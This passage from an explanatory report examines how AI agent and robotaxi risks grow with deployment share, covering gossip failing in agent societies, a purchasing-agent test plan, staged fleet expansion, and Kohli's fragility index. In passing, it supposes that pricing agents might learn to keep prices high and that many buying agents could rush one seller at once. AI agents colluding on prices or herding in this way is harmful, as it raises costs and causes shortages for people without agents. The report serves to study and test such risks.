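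#### When gossip stops working

In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) try to predict the population size at which a safeguard stops working. They multiply how often the safeguard affects a decision by how much it changes the decision when it does. If there are several routes of influence, they add the products, and they make no overall prediction if they can't measure every route.

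In one simulation with programmed agents, each victim of cheating told four others about the cheat. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75 to 1.3 percent, and the punishment of cheats almost disappeared. The agents would still have reacted to gossip, but it rarely reached them. A public record kept the information available in about 93 percent of decisions.

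The theory predicts that gossip starts to fail at a population size proportional to the number of people who hear each report multiplied by how long they remember it. This rule did not hold in the first test, where agents could remember only 20 reports and new ones probably pushed out the old. It held after the researchers removed the memory limit and changed how they measured the point of failure.

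The same kind of failure occurred in a society of language models. Gossip led to ten punishments when there were 8 agents, but didn't affect any of 945 decisions when there were 64. A marketplace that relied on buyers' agents to warn each other about dishonest sellers could therefore pass a small trial and lose that protection soon afterwards, as more agents joined.

How the marketplace presents complaints could also matter. When agents read that five participants had reported someone, the stated population size did not detectably affect their decisions. When the report also gave the percentage, agents became more forgiving as the stated population grew. Five complaints are 12.5 percent of 40 buyers but 0.5 percent of 1,000, so a percentage could make a growing number of victims seem insignificant.

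Wu and Xiao's other predictions had mixed results. All 20 values they predicted for an outside library of cooperation games were correct, but the games had no randomness, so this mainly checked the mathematics. For another published model, they predicted the right kind of change but at a population 2 to 2.5 times too small. They also expected one language model's behaviour to stay constant as the stated population grew, but it changed. Their method seems useful for choosing which population sizes to test, but not precise enough to replace testing.

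#### Thresholds in population size

Crawley and Tanaka (2026) show in *Ecology of AI Agents* that, in theory, a population of agents can also have a critical size even when no single agent becomes more capable. If cooperation makes a group more capable as it grows, the population may shrink when it starts below that size and grow when it starts above it. A test with a small group could then give unwarranted reassurance about a larger one. However, Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't use it to make numerical predictions.

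### How far to trust a simulated population

Simulated people are a weak point of any test that mixes people and agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in a large cooperation experiment and found that a group-level match does not guarantee that individuals behave alike. Simulated people might therefore produce the right total at one deployment share and the wrong one at another. In the two-road experiment, simulated people who didn't adapt to the agents as real people did would have made a 50 percent share look much more dangerous than it was.

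Simulations also tend to leave out institutions. Real buyers can demand refunds, banks can block suspicious payments, and marketplaces can suspend a seller, so a simulation without these protections may exaggerate the harm. Giving them unlimited capacity could hide real harm, because a refund office that handles 100 complaints a day may fail when 10,000 agents complain in the same hour. The simulated office should have a realistic number of staff.

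Results can go out of date quickly. Wu and Xiao found that one model's rate of giving to a stranger rose from about 60 to 93 percent within days under the same product name. The direction of an effect was usually more stable than its size, so a finding that false reports increase losses may stay accurate longer than an estimate that they double losses. An agent's surroundings change too. Reid and colleagues (2026) give the example of a booking agent that passes a test with a handful of competitors and faces dozens six months later.

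Cost limits how realistic a test can be. If 2,000 language-model agents each made one decision a day for 30 days, a single run would take 60,000 decisions. Twelve runs at each of eight proportions of harmful agents would take 5.76 million. Assuming one cent per decision, testing one society size would cost $57,600, and agents that search the web and reason at length could cost far more. This helps explain why researchers use programmed rules, prewritten strategies or very small models.

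Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. That is five times the size of the largest society in *WolfSociety*, and a thousand times the number of language-model agents in it. Extending the *WolfSociety* rule from 2,000 agents to a million would give a critical fraction of about 0.55 percent. The uncertainty in the exponent alone gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 percent, and nobody has tested whether the rule still holds at that size.

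Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. A rate of 1 percent and a factor of 5 would give an estimate of 5 percent. This is sensible for failures that the simulation has produced. If it has produced none, the estimate is zero whatever the factor, so the method would miss a failure that appears only in populations larger than any tested. They recommend moving from simulations to isolated tests with realistic conditions, then to a limited pilot, and investigating any disagreement between stages before continuing.

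### A test plan for purchasing agents

A company preparing to release an agent that buys household goods in an online marketplace might worry most that many copies will rush to the same seller. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes how a small price cut could make a large population of consumer agents switch to one seller at once. That seller then raises its price, and the agents all move to another.

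**Start with a prediction.** The test marketplace has 10 sellers and 1,000 buyers, so each seller normally has 100 customers. Each seller has enough stock for 250 orders a day. The company measures how often a buyer switches when another seller cuts its price by 5 percent. Suppose that 90 percent of agents and 5 percent of people switch. If p is the agents' share of buyers, the discounted seller should receive

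100 + 900 × [0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)] = 145 + 765p

orders. It runs out of stock when p passes about 14 percent. In a marketplace with 20 such sellers and 2,000 buyers, the formula becomes 195 + 1,615p, and the critical share drops to about 3 percent.

| Agents' share of buyers | Orders with 1,000 buyers | Unfilled | Orders with 2,000 buyers | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 145 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
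| 10% | 222 | 0 | 357 | 107 |
| 25% | 336 | 86 | 599 | 349 |
| 50% | 528 | 278 | 1,003 | 753 |
| 100% | 910 | 660 | 1,810 | 1,560 |

A test with 1,000 buyers at a 10 percent share would show no shortage, but the same share would cause one in a marketplace twice the size. The larger marketplace has twice as much total stock, but the one discounted seller has the same amount as before and attracts buyers from 19 competitors instead of 9. If each buyer compared prices at only nine other sellers, chosen at random, the critical share in the larger marketplace would return to about 14 percent. Limiting how many sellers an agent checks might therefore prevent a rush, though buyers would miss some bargains.

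The company would vary one thing at a time. It would first run the real agents with 1,000 buyers at deployment shares of 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. It would then hold the share at 10 percent and compare 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 buyers, adding sellers in proportion. A third set of runs would add buyers without adding sellers, to measure the effect of crowding. Each run would last a simulated week to give sellers time to change their prices and agents time to react.

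The company should vary who its purchasing agents interact with. In some runs, people would set the sellers' prices once a day. In others, pricing agents would change them every few minutes and might learn to keep them high. The company should also invite competitors to enter their purchasing agents, or at least build several versions of its own with different models and shopping rules.

The company should add shocks to the test, including the price cut, a large seller closing without warning, and false product reviews. In one set of runs, every agent would read the same false review, and in another, each agent would read a different one. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the harm comes from shared errors, which Ross and colleagues' market simulation left open.

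The company should record prices and failed orders separately for people and for agents' owners. At a 25 percent share in the smaller marketplace, for example, the discounted seller should receive about 228 orders from agents and 109 from people. If the agents order first, all of their orders succeed and about 86 of the people's orders fail. A test that measured only the results for agents' owners would miss those failures. The company should also record sellers' losses and how long the marketplace takes to recover.

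**The company should decide before testing what counts as failure.** It might refuse to release the agent if, at any tested share, people without agents pay over 2 percent more than they would in a marketplace with no agents. It could also set a limit on failed orders for essential goods such as baby formula. Sixty runs under one condition without a serious shortage would support a claim that such shortages occur in less than about 5 percent of runs under that condition. If each agent made one decision a day, 60 week-long runs with 1,000 agents would require 420,000 decisions and cost $4,200 at the price assumed earlier.

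**Fixes also need testing.** A random delay of up to an hour before each purchase would spread out the rush and give the seller time to update its stock. The marketplace could also reserve some stock for people, or warn agents when a seller is about to run out. The company should test this warning on the whole population, because the warning in the two-road experiment made crowding worse when every agent received it.

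The company could replace some of the simulated people with real ones by paying a few hundred people to shop alongside the agents, concentrating on agent shares just below and above the predicted threshold for shortages. It should repeat those runs after every major model update. If shortages begin at 5 percent instead of the predicted 14, the company has probably missed a mechanism, such as agents copying each other's choices, and should find it before releasing the agent.

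## Expanding a deployment in stages and watching for warning signs

The purchasing agent could pass every simulated test and still fail in a real marketplace because the simulation left something out. The company can limit the damage by releasing the agent to a few percent of buyers and checking the results before adding more. Many companies already expand gradually for commercial reasons, but this tests safety only if someone decides beforehand how large each stage may be, what to measure, and which results will stop or reverse the expansion. Otherwise, a company that has paid for 10,000 robotaxis will be tempted to dismiss a bad month as chance.

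### Stages for a robotaxi fleet

Suppose a city has 100,000 vehicles on its roads at busy times, and a company wants 30,000 of them to be its robotaxis. The city allows 1,000 at first, then 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000, with at least 90 days at each stage. It also limits standoffs, in which two robotaxis block each other for over a minute, to 20 a day. The company's remote staff must be able to keep up with help requests in a power cut, and after an outage the company must clear its stranded cars within an hour.

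The table projects what happens if the company changes nothing as it grows. In this invented example, each robotaxi meets 2,000 vehicles a day, and one in 10,000 meetings between robotaxis ends in a standoff. In a power cut, each car sends four requests an hour, and each request takes a minute. After an outage, 4 percent of the cars need a person to retrieve them, and the company's 20 crews can retrieve 60 cars an hour.

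| Robotaxis | Share of traffic | Standoffs per day | Operators needed in a power cut | Time to clear stranded cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 67 | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 3% | 9 | 200 | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 667 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 30,000 | 30% | 900 | 2,000 | 20 hours |

With 67 operators, the first 1,000 cars meet all three limits. Before the fleet grows to 3,000, the company has to double its crews and either triple its operators or reduce the rate of help requests. Before it grows to 10,000, the company also has to cut the rate of standoffs to a fifth. Hiring in proportion to the fleet won't solve that problem, because standoffs grow with the square of the number of cars.

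The city should apply its limits to the projection for the next stage, then check whether the projection was right. Suppose 3,000 cars have 16 standoffs a day when the city expected 9. That is under the limit, but over 90 days it adds up to 1,440 standoffs instead of 810, a gap too large to be bad luck. The projection must have missed something, such as cars clustering near stations, and the fleet should stay at 3,000 until the company finds out what. Projecting to only triple the current share also magnifies measurement errors much less than projecting from 5 percent to saturation, which multiplied them by about 1,900 in the invented town.

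If a failure is only projected, it is enough to stop expanding the fleet. If the fleet actually breaks a limit, for example because standoffs stay above 20 a day for two weeks, it should return to its previous size. A major software update should restart the 90 days, since the earlier data came from different software.

Two experts, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings (a former adviser to the US road safety regulator), want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman wants proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, and Cummings wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

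Recent robotaxi laws concentrate on emergencies. California's Assembly Bill 1777 requires emergency geofencing, which keeps robotaxis out of a marked area, and lets police issue citations to their manufacturers (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026). A later law, Senate Bill 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Texas will require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

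An emergency plan that works for 1,000 cars may fail for 10,000. The 30-minute threshold seems too generous for a large fleet. If 50 cars each blocked a fire engine for 20 minutes, none of the delays would reach the threshold.

### Four quantities to monitor

Standoffs and slow answers are specific to robotaxis, but four other quantities apply to most AI systems: how correlated their errors are, how they respond to a common shock, how much spare capacity they have, and their loop gain.

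Testers can measure the response to a common shock by giving many systems the same disturbance, such as a dark traffic light, and counting how many react in the same way within ten minutes. Spare capacity is the load that staff or servers can handle divided by the load a shock would bring. Ordinary waiting times are a poor substitute because they can stay under half a second until a shock overloads the system. To estimate loop gain, testers can cause a small disturbance and measure how much further disturbance it causes. If 100 help requests lead to another 40 from blocked cars, the gain is 0.4.

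Correlation seems harder to measure, because it apparently requires comparing every client or car with every other. Kohli shows that a total is enough. Each investment platform divides each client's net trade for the day by the usual size of that client's trades, so that every client's number has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If S is the sum of these numbers over N clients, and ρ is the average correlation between two clients, then

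average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

With 10,000 independent clients, S² averages 10,000, so the total S is typically about 100 above or below zero. If the correlation is 0.01, S² averages about 1,010,000 and S is typically about 1,005 above or below zero. The effective number of independent systems is N² divided by the average of S², which is 99 here, the same as for a fleet of 10,000 cars with that correlation.

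Platforms can add up their totals without revealing them. In a simple version, a platform with a total of 300 and one with a total of −120 agree on a secret random number, such as 5,017. One adds it and reports 5,317, while the other subtracts it and reports −5,137. The reports still add up to 180. With only two platforms, each could subtract its own total from 180 to find the other's, so the method needs at least three platforms, with a different secret number for each pair.

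Because the final sum could still reveal something about an unusual client, the platforms limit how much any client can contribute and add random noise of a known size. An analyst can correct for the noise by subtracting its variance from the average of S². In Kohli's simulations with 100,000 clients, even the strictest privacy setting typically changed the estimated effective number by only 0.2 percent.

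Having too few days of data is a bigger problem. If the daily totals follow a bell curve and are independent, the estimate's typical error is about 15 percent after 90 days. Privacy noise matters more when a supervisor has to act on one day's total. When Kohli used the noisy total to decide when to cap agents' trading, the cap applied on an extra 23 percent of days with 100,000 clients at the strictest setting, but on no extra days with 10 million clients.

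### Kohli's fragility index

A high correlation isn't necessarily dangerous. If 10,000 clients all sell one dollar's worth of shares at the same moment, their trades are perfectly correlated and the market won't notice. Kohli's fragility index therefore also includes how much the agents trade and how easily prices move:

index = 10,000 × Yσ√s / (1 − κ)

Here s is the typical size of the agents' combined daily buying or selling, as a fraction of the market's daily volume. σ is the market's daily volatility, and Y measures how strongly large orders move prices. Kohli estimates the loop gain, κ, as the product of how far prices move with the agents' trading and how much the agents trade after prices move. Quadrupling s doubles the index, and so does raising κ from 0 to 0.5.

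To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies for five years each, with randomly chosen deployment shares, selling rules, AI companies and market conditions. Kohli calculated each candidate measure from the first half of an economy's history and used it to predict how far the agents would push the market down in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods in the second half. Kohli fitted the predictions on 160 economies and checked them on the other 80.

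| Measure from the first half | Variation in later losses explained |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without loop gain | 56% |
| Size of agents' combined daily trading | 35% |
| Deployment share | 23% |
| Correlation between agents' opinions | 12% |
| Correlation between clients' trades | 1% |
| Concentration among AI companies | None |

The index did much better than deployment share, which suggests that a limit on share alone is a crude safeguard. But the index's predictions were still off by an average of 39 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), in economies where the median loss was 87 basis points.

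Removing the loop gain made no difference, probably because it was small in nearly all of these economies. The test therefore shows little about whether the index could warn of a critical share, where loop gain would matter most.

Nobody has tested the index outside simulation. The same model inspired the formula and generated the simulated economies, so the index may do worse in a real market that follows different rules. Kohli says the conversion from index to losses will need recalculating once data on agents' trading exist. Supervisors could start collecting those data now, while agents manage little money and a mistake in the index would cause only small losses.

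### Rehearsing emergencies

The city can learn little about how a fleet will respond to a power cut by monitoring it on ordinary days, so it should rehearse one, which it can do without turning off any traffic lights. The company could send its remote staff artificial requests at the rate it expects from the next stage's fleet, and measure how long they take to answer. On a closed site, it could disconnect 50 cars at once and see how many leave the travel lanes without help. Some rehearsals should be unannounced, because a company that knows the date can bring in extra staff.

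According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), an October 2025 paper co-written by Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, argues that regulators should require robotaxi companies to join simulations of different emergencies, so that officials learn before a real emergency whether the companies can meet their obligations.

Wansley and Smith have also called for emergency planning that accounts for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, roads blocked by automated vehicles, and "mass dependence on AVs." Smith wants local officials involved, since they are often well informed but have little power. He points out that a US government advisory committee, which the government has since disbanded, recommended "break-the-glass plans" in late 2024, along with a study of how losing skilled workers would affect an evacuation. If robotaxis replaced most taxi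 and bus drivers, a city might have plenty of buses in a flood but hardly anybody to drive them.

Smith has spent four years arguing for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", an industry term for the state a car reaches when it can't continue its trip. He thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, should not qualify as highly automated. A rehearsal could test whether cars do this. The standard becomes more important as the fleet grows, because a hundred paused cars can close a district to traffic.

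Companies can rehearse the loss of a shared AI model by switching it off for an hour and seeing what their agents do. The agents might all turn to the same backup and overload it. Kohli cites an estimate that one company had 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. If its models went offline and every other company could serve 50 percent more people than usual, they would absorb only about 10 of those 80 percentage points. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns that heavy reliance on a few outside providers increases operational risk for companies and public authorities.

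### Market-wide exercises

A bank can rehearse its own failures but can't find out alone what happens when every other bank reacts too. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has run exercises in which financial firms respond to a crisis over several rounds, learning what the others did after each one. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, that AI makes such exercises more important.

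Organisers could use these rounds to estimate loop gain. Suppose firms say they would sell £10 billion of shares after some bad news. The organisers tell them how far these sales have pushed prices down, and the firms sell another £6 billion, then £3.6 billion in the round after that. The loop gain is 0.6, and total sales will approach £25 billion. An exercise with a single round would have recorded only the first £10 billion.

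Firms could have their AI agents answer directly, which would be more realistic than asking managers to guess what the agents would do. The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets through Project Logos, with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Language models act as portfolio managers, and the researchers want to know which features of the agents lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. This could work for shares, because people can usually wait an hour to sell them, but using the same switch on a fleet of robotaxis would leave them stopped in the road.

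In January 2026, a committee of British MPs criticised the financial regulators for taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank of England disagreed and told the committee in April that it was running scenarios and simulations (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

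The Bank has since announced that its 2027 operational resilience test will include threats from advanced AI, and that it is preparing an exercise in how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports. These plans address attacks and disrupted services, not many agents selling at once. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide market exercise, but in October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank had not decided.

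There may still be time to prepare. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's financial policy committee considers the use of AI agents in critical financial functions limited, and wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. In a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms rather than trades, so they don't measure the agents' deployment share, which one large bank could affect more than a hundred small firms.

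### What staged expansion can miss

A 90-day stage may end before anything goes wrong. If a major power cut happens about once in five years, each stage has a 5 percent chance of including one, and the four stages together have an 18 percent chance. The hypothetical fleet would probably reach 30,000 cars without facing one. Rehearsals help only with emergencies that somebody has thought of. For example, Waymo's fix for dark traffic lights did not prevent the Fourth of July gridlock.

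Early-warning statistics can also fail. As loop gain approaches 1, disturbances take longer to die out, so a measurement usually varies more and resembles the previous day's value more closely. A supervisor could watch for both signs without understanding the mechanism. In Kohli's simulated market, however, variability barely rose, even when the agents' share reached 15 percent, and the correlation between one day's return and the next fell from −0.06 to −0.09 instead of rising. This is a limited test, because that market had no critical share to approach.

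Overloads can give even less warning. In the earlier purchasing example, a count of failed orders would have stayed at zero up to the critical share. Counting the remaining stock would have shown the problem coming, so it is usually better to measure how close a system is to its limit than to wait for failures.

A deployment becomes harder to reverse as people come to depend on it. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The state could act quickly because nearly everyone else on the freeways was still driving their own car. If robotaxis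 carried half of all commuters, officials would face great pressure not to ban them.

A city could therefore limit robotaxis at each stage to the share of trips it could cover without them. If its buses and remaining drivers could take on another 8 percent of trips at short notice, robotaxis should not carry more than 8 percent until that reserve grows. The reserve would cost money every year and sit idle most of the time, so it would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

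The combined share can also grow large even when each company's share is limited. Three companies that each stay at 10 percent of traffic together make up 30 percent, and their cars may get in each other's way as much as copies of one car would. AI agents are harder for a supervisor to count than robotaxis are for a city, and Kohli notes that several consumer products run on the same underlying models, so different brands may be running the same system. A supervisor would need every platform to report its agents' activity, perhaps through pooled totals, and would have to set a limit on the sum.

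### The cost of delay

The strongest objection to expanding in stages is that a cautious limit can lead to more deaths if the system is already safer than what it replaces. Waymo reports that its cars had about three serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. If a limit had halved that distance and average human drivers had covered the rest, there would have been about 27 more of these crashes. There would still have been an increase, though probably a smaller one, if some passengers had taken a bus or stayed at home instead.

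How long it is worth delaying expansion depends on what the delay might reveal. Suppose the invented city has 100 serious-injury crashes a year, and robotaxis prevent 80 percent of those in the traffic they replace. Keeping their share at 3 percent instead of 10 percent then allows 5.6 more such crashes a year, or about 1.4 in 90 days. If a 90-day delay has a 5 percent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause 50 serious-injury crashes, it prevents 2.5 on average, which is more than the 1.4 it allows. If it took a whole year to get the same 5 percent chance, the delay would allow more crashes than it prevented. A regulator should therefore have to say what it expects to learn from another three months, and let the fleet grow if it can't.

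The city can also save time by rehearsing the next stage while the current one is still running. Since the limits apply to one city's traffic, a company can keep expanding elsewhere while one city tests a higher share, as long as the company's remote staff and servers can support the combined fleet.

A badly designed stopping rule could do harm, for example by halting a fleet's expansion near the share at which violations peaked in the roundabout simulation. If there is good evidence that a higher share would be safer, it may be better to move through the dangerous range quickly, or to automate one district completely, than to stop partway.

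The objection is much weaker for AI trading agents. Investors might lose some convenience and returns if these agents are kept at 5 percent of a market for another year, but the delay is unlikely to kill anyone.
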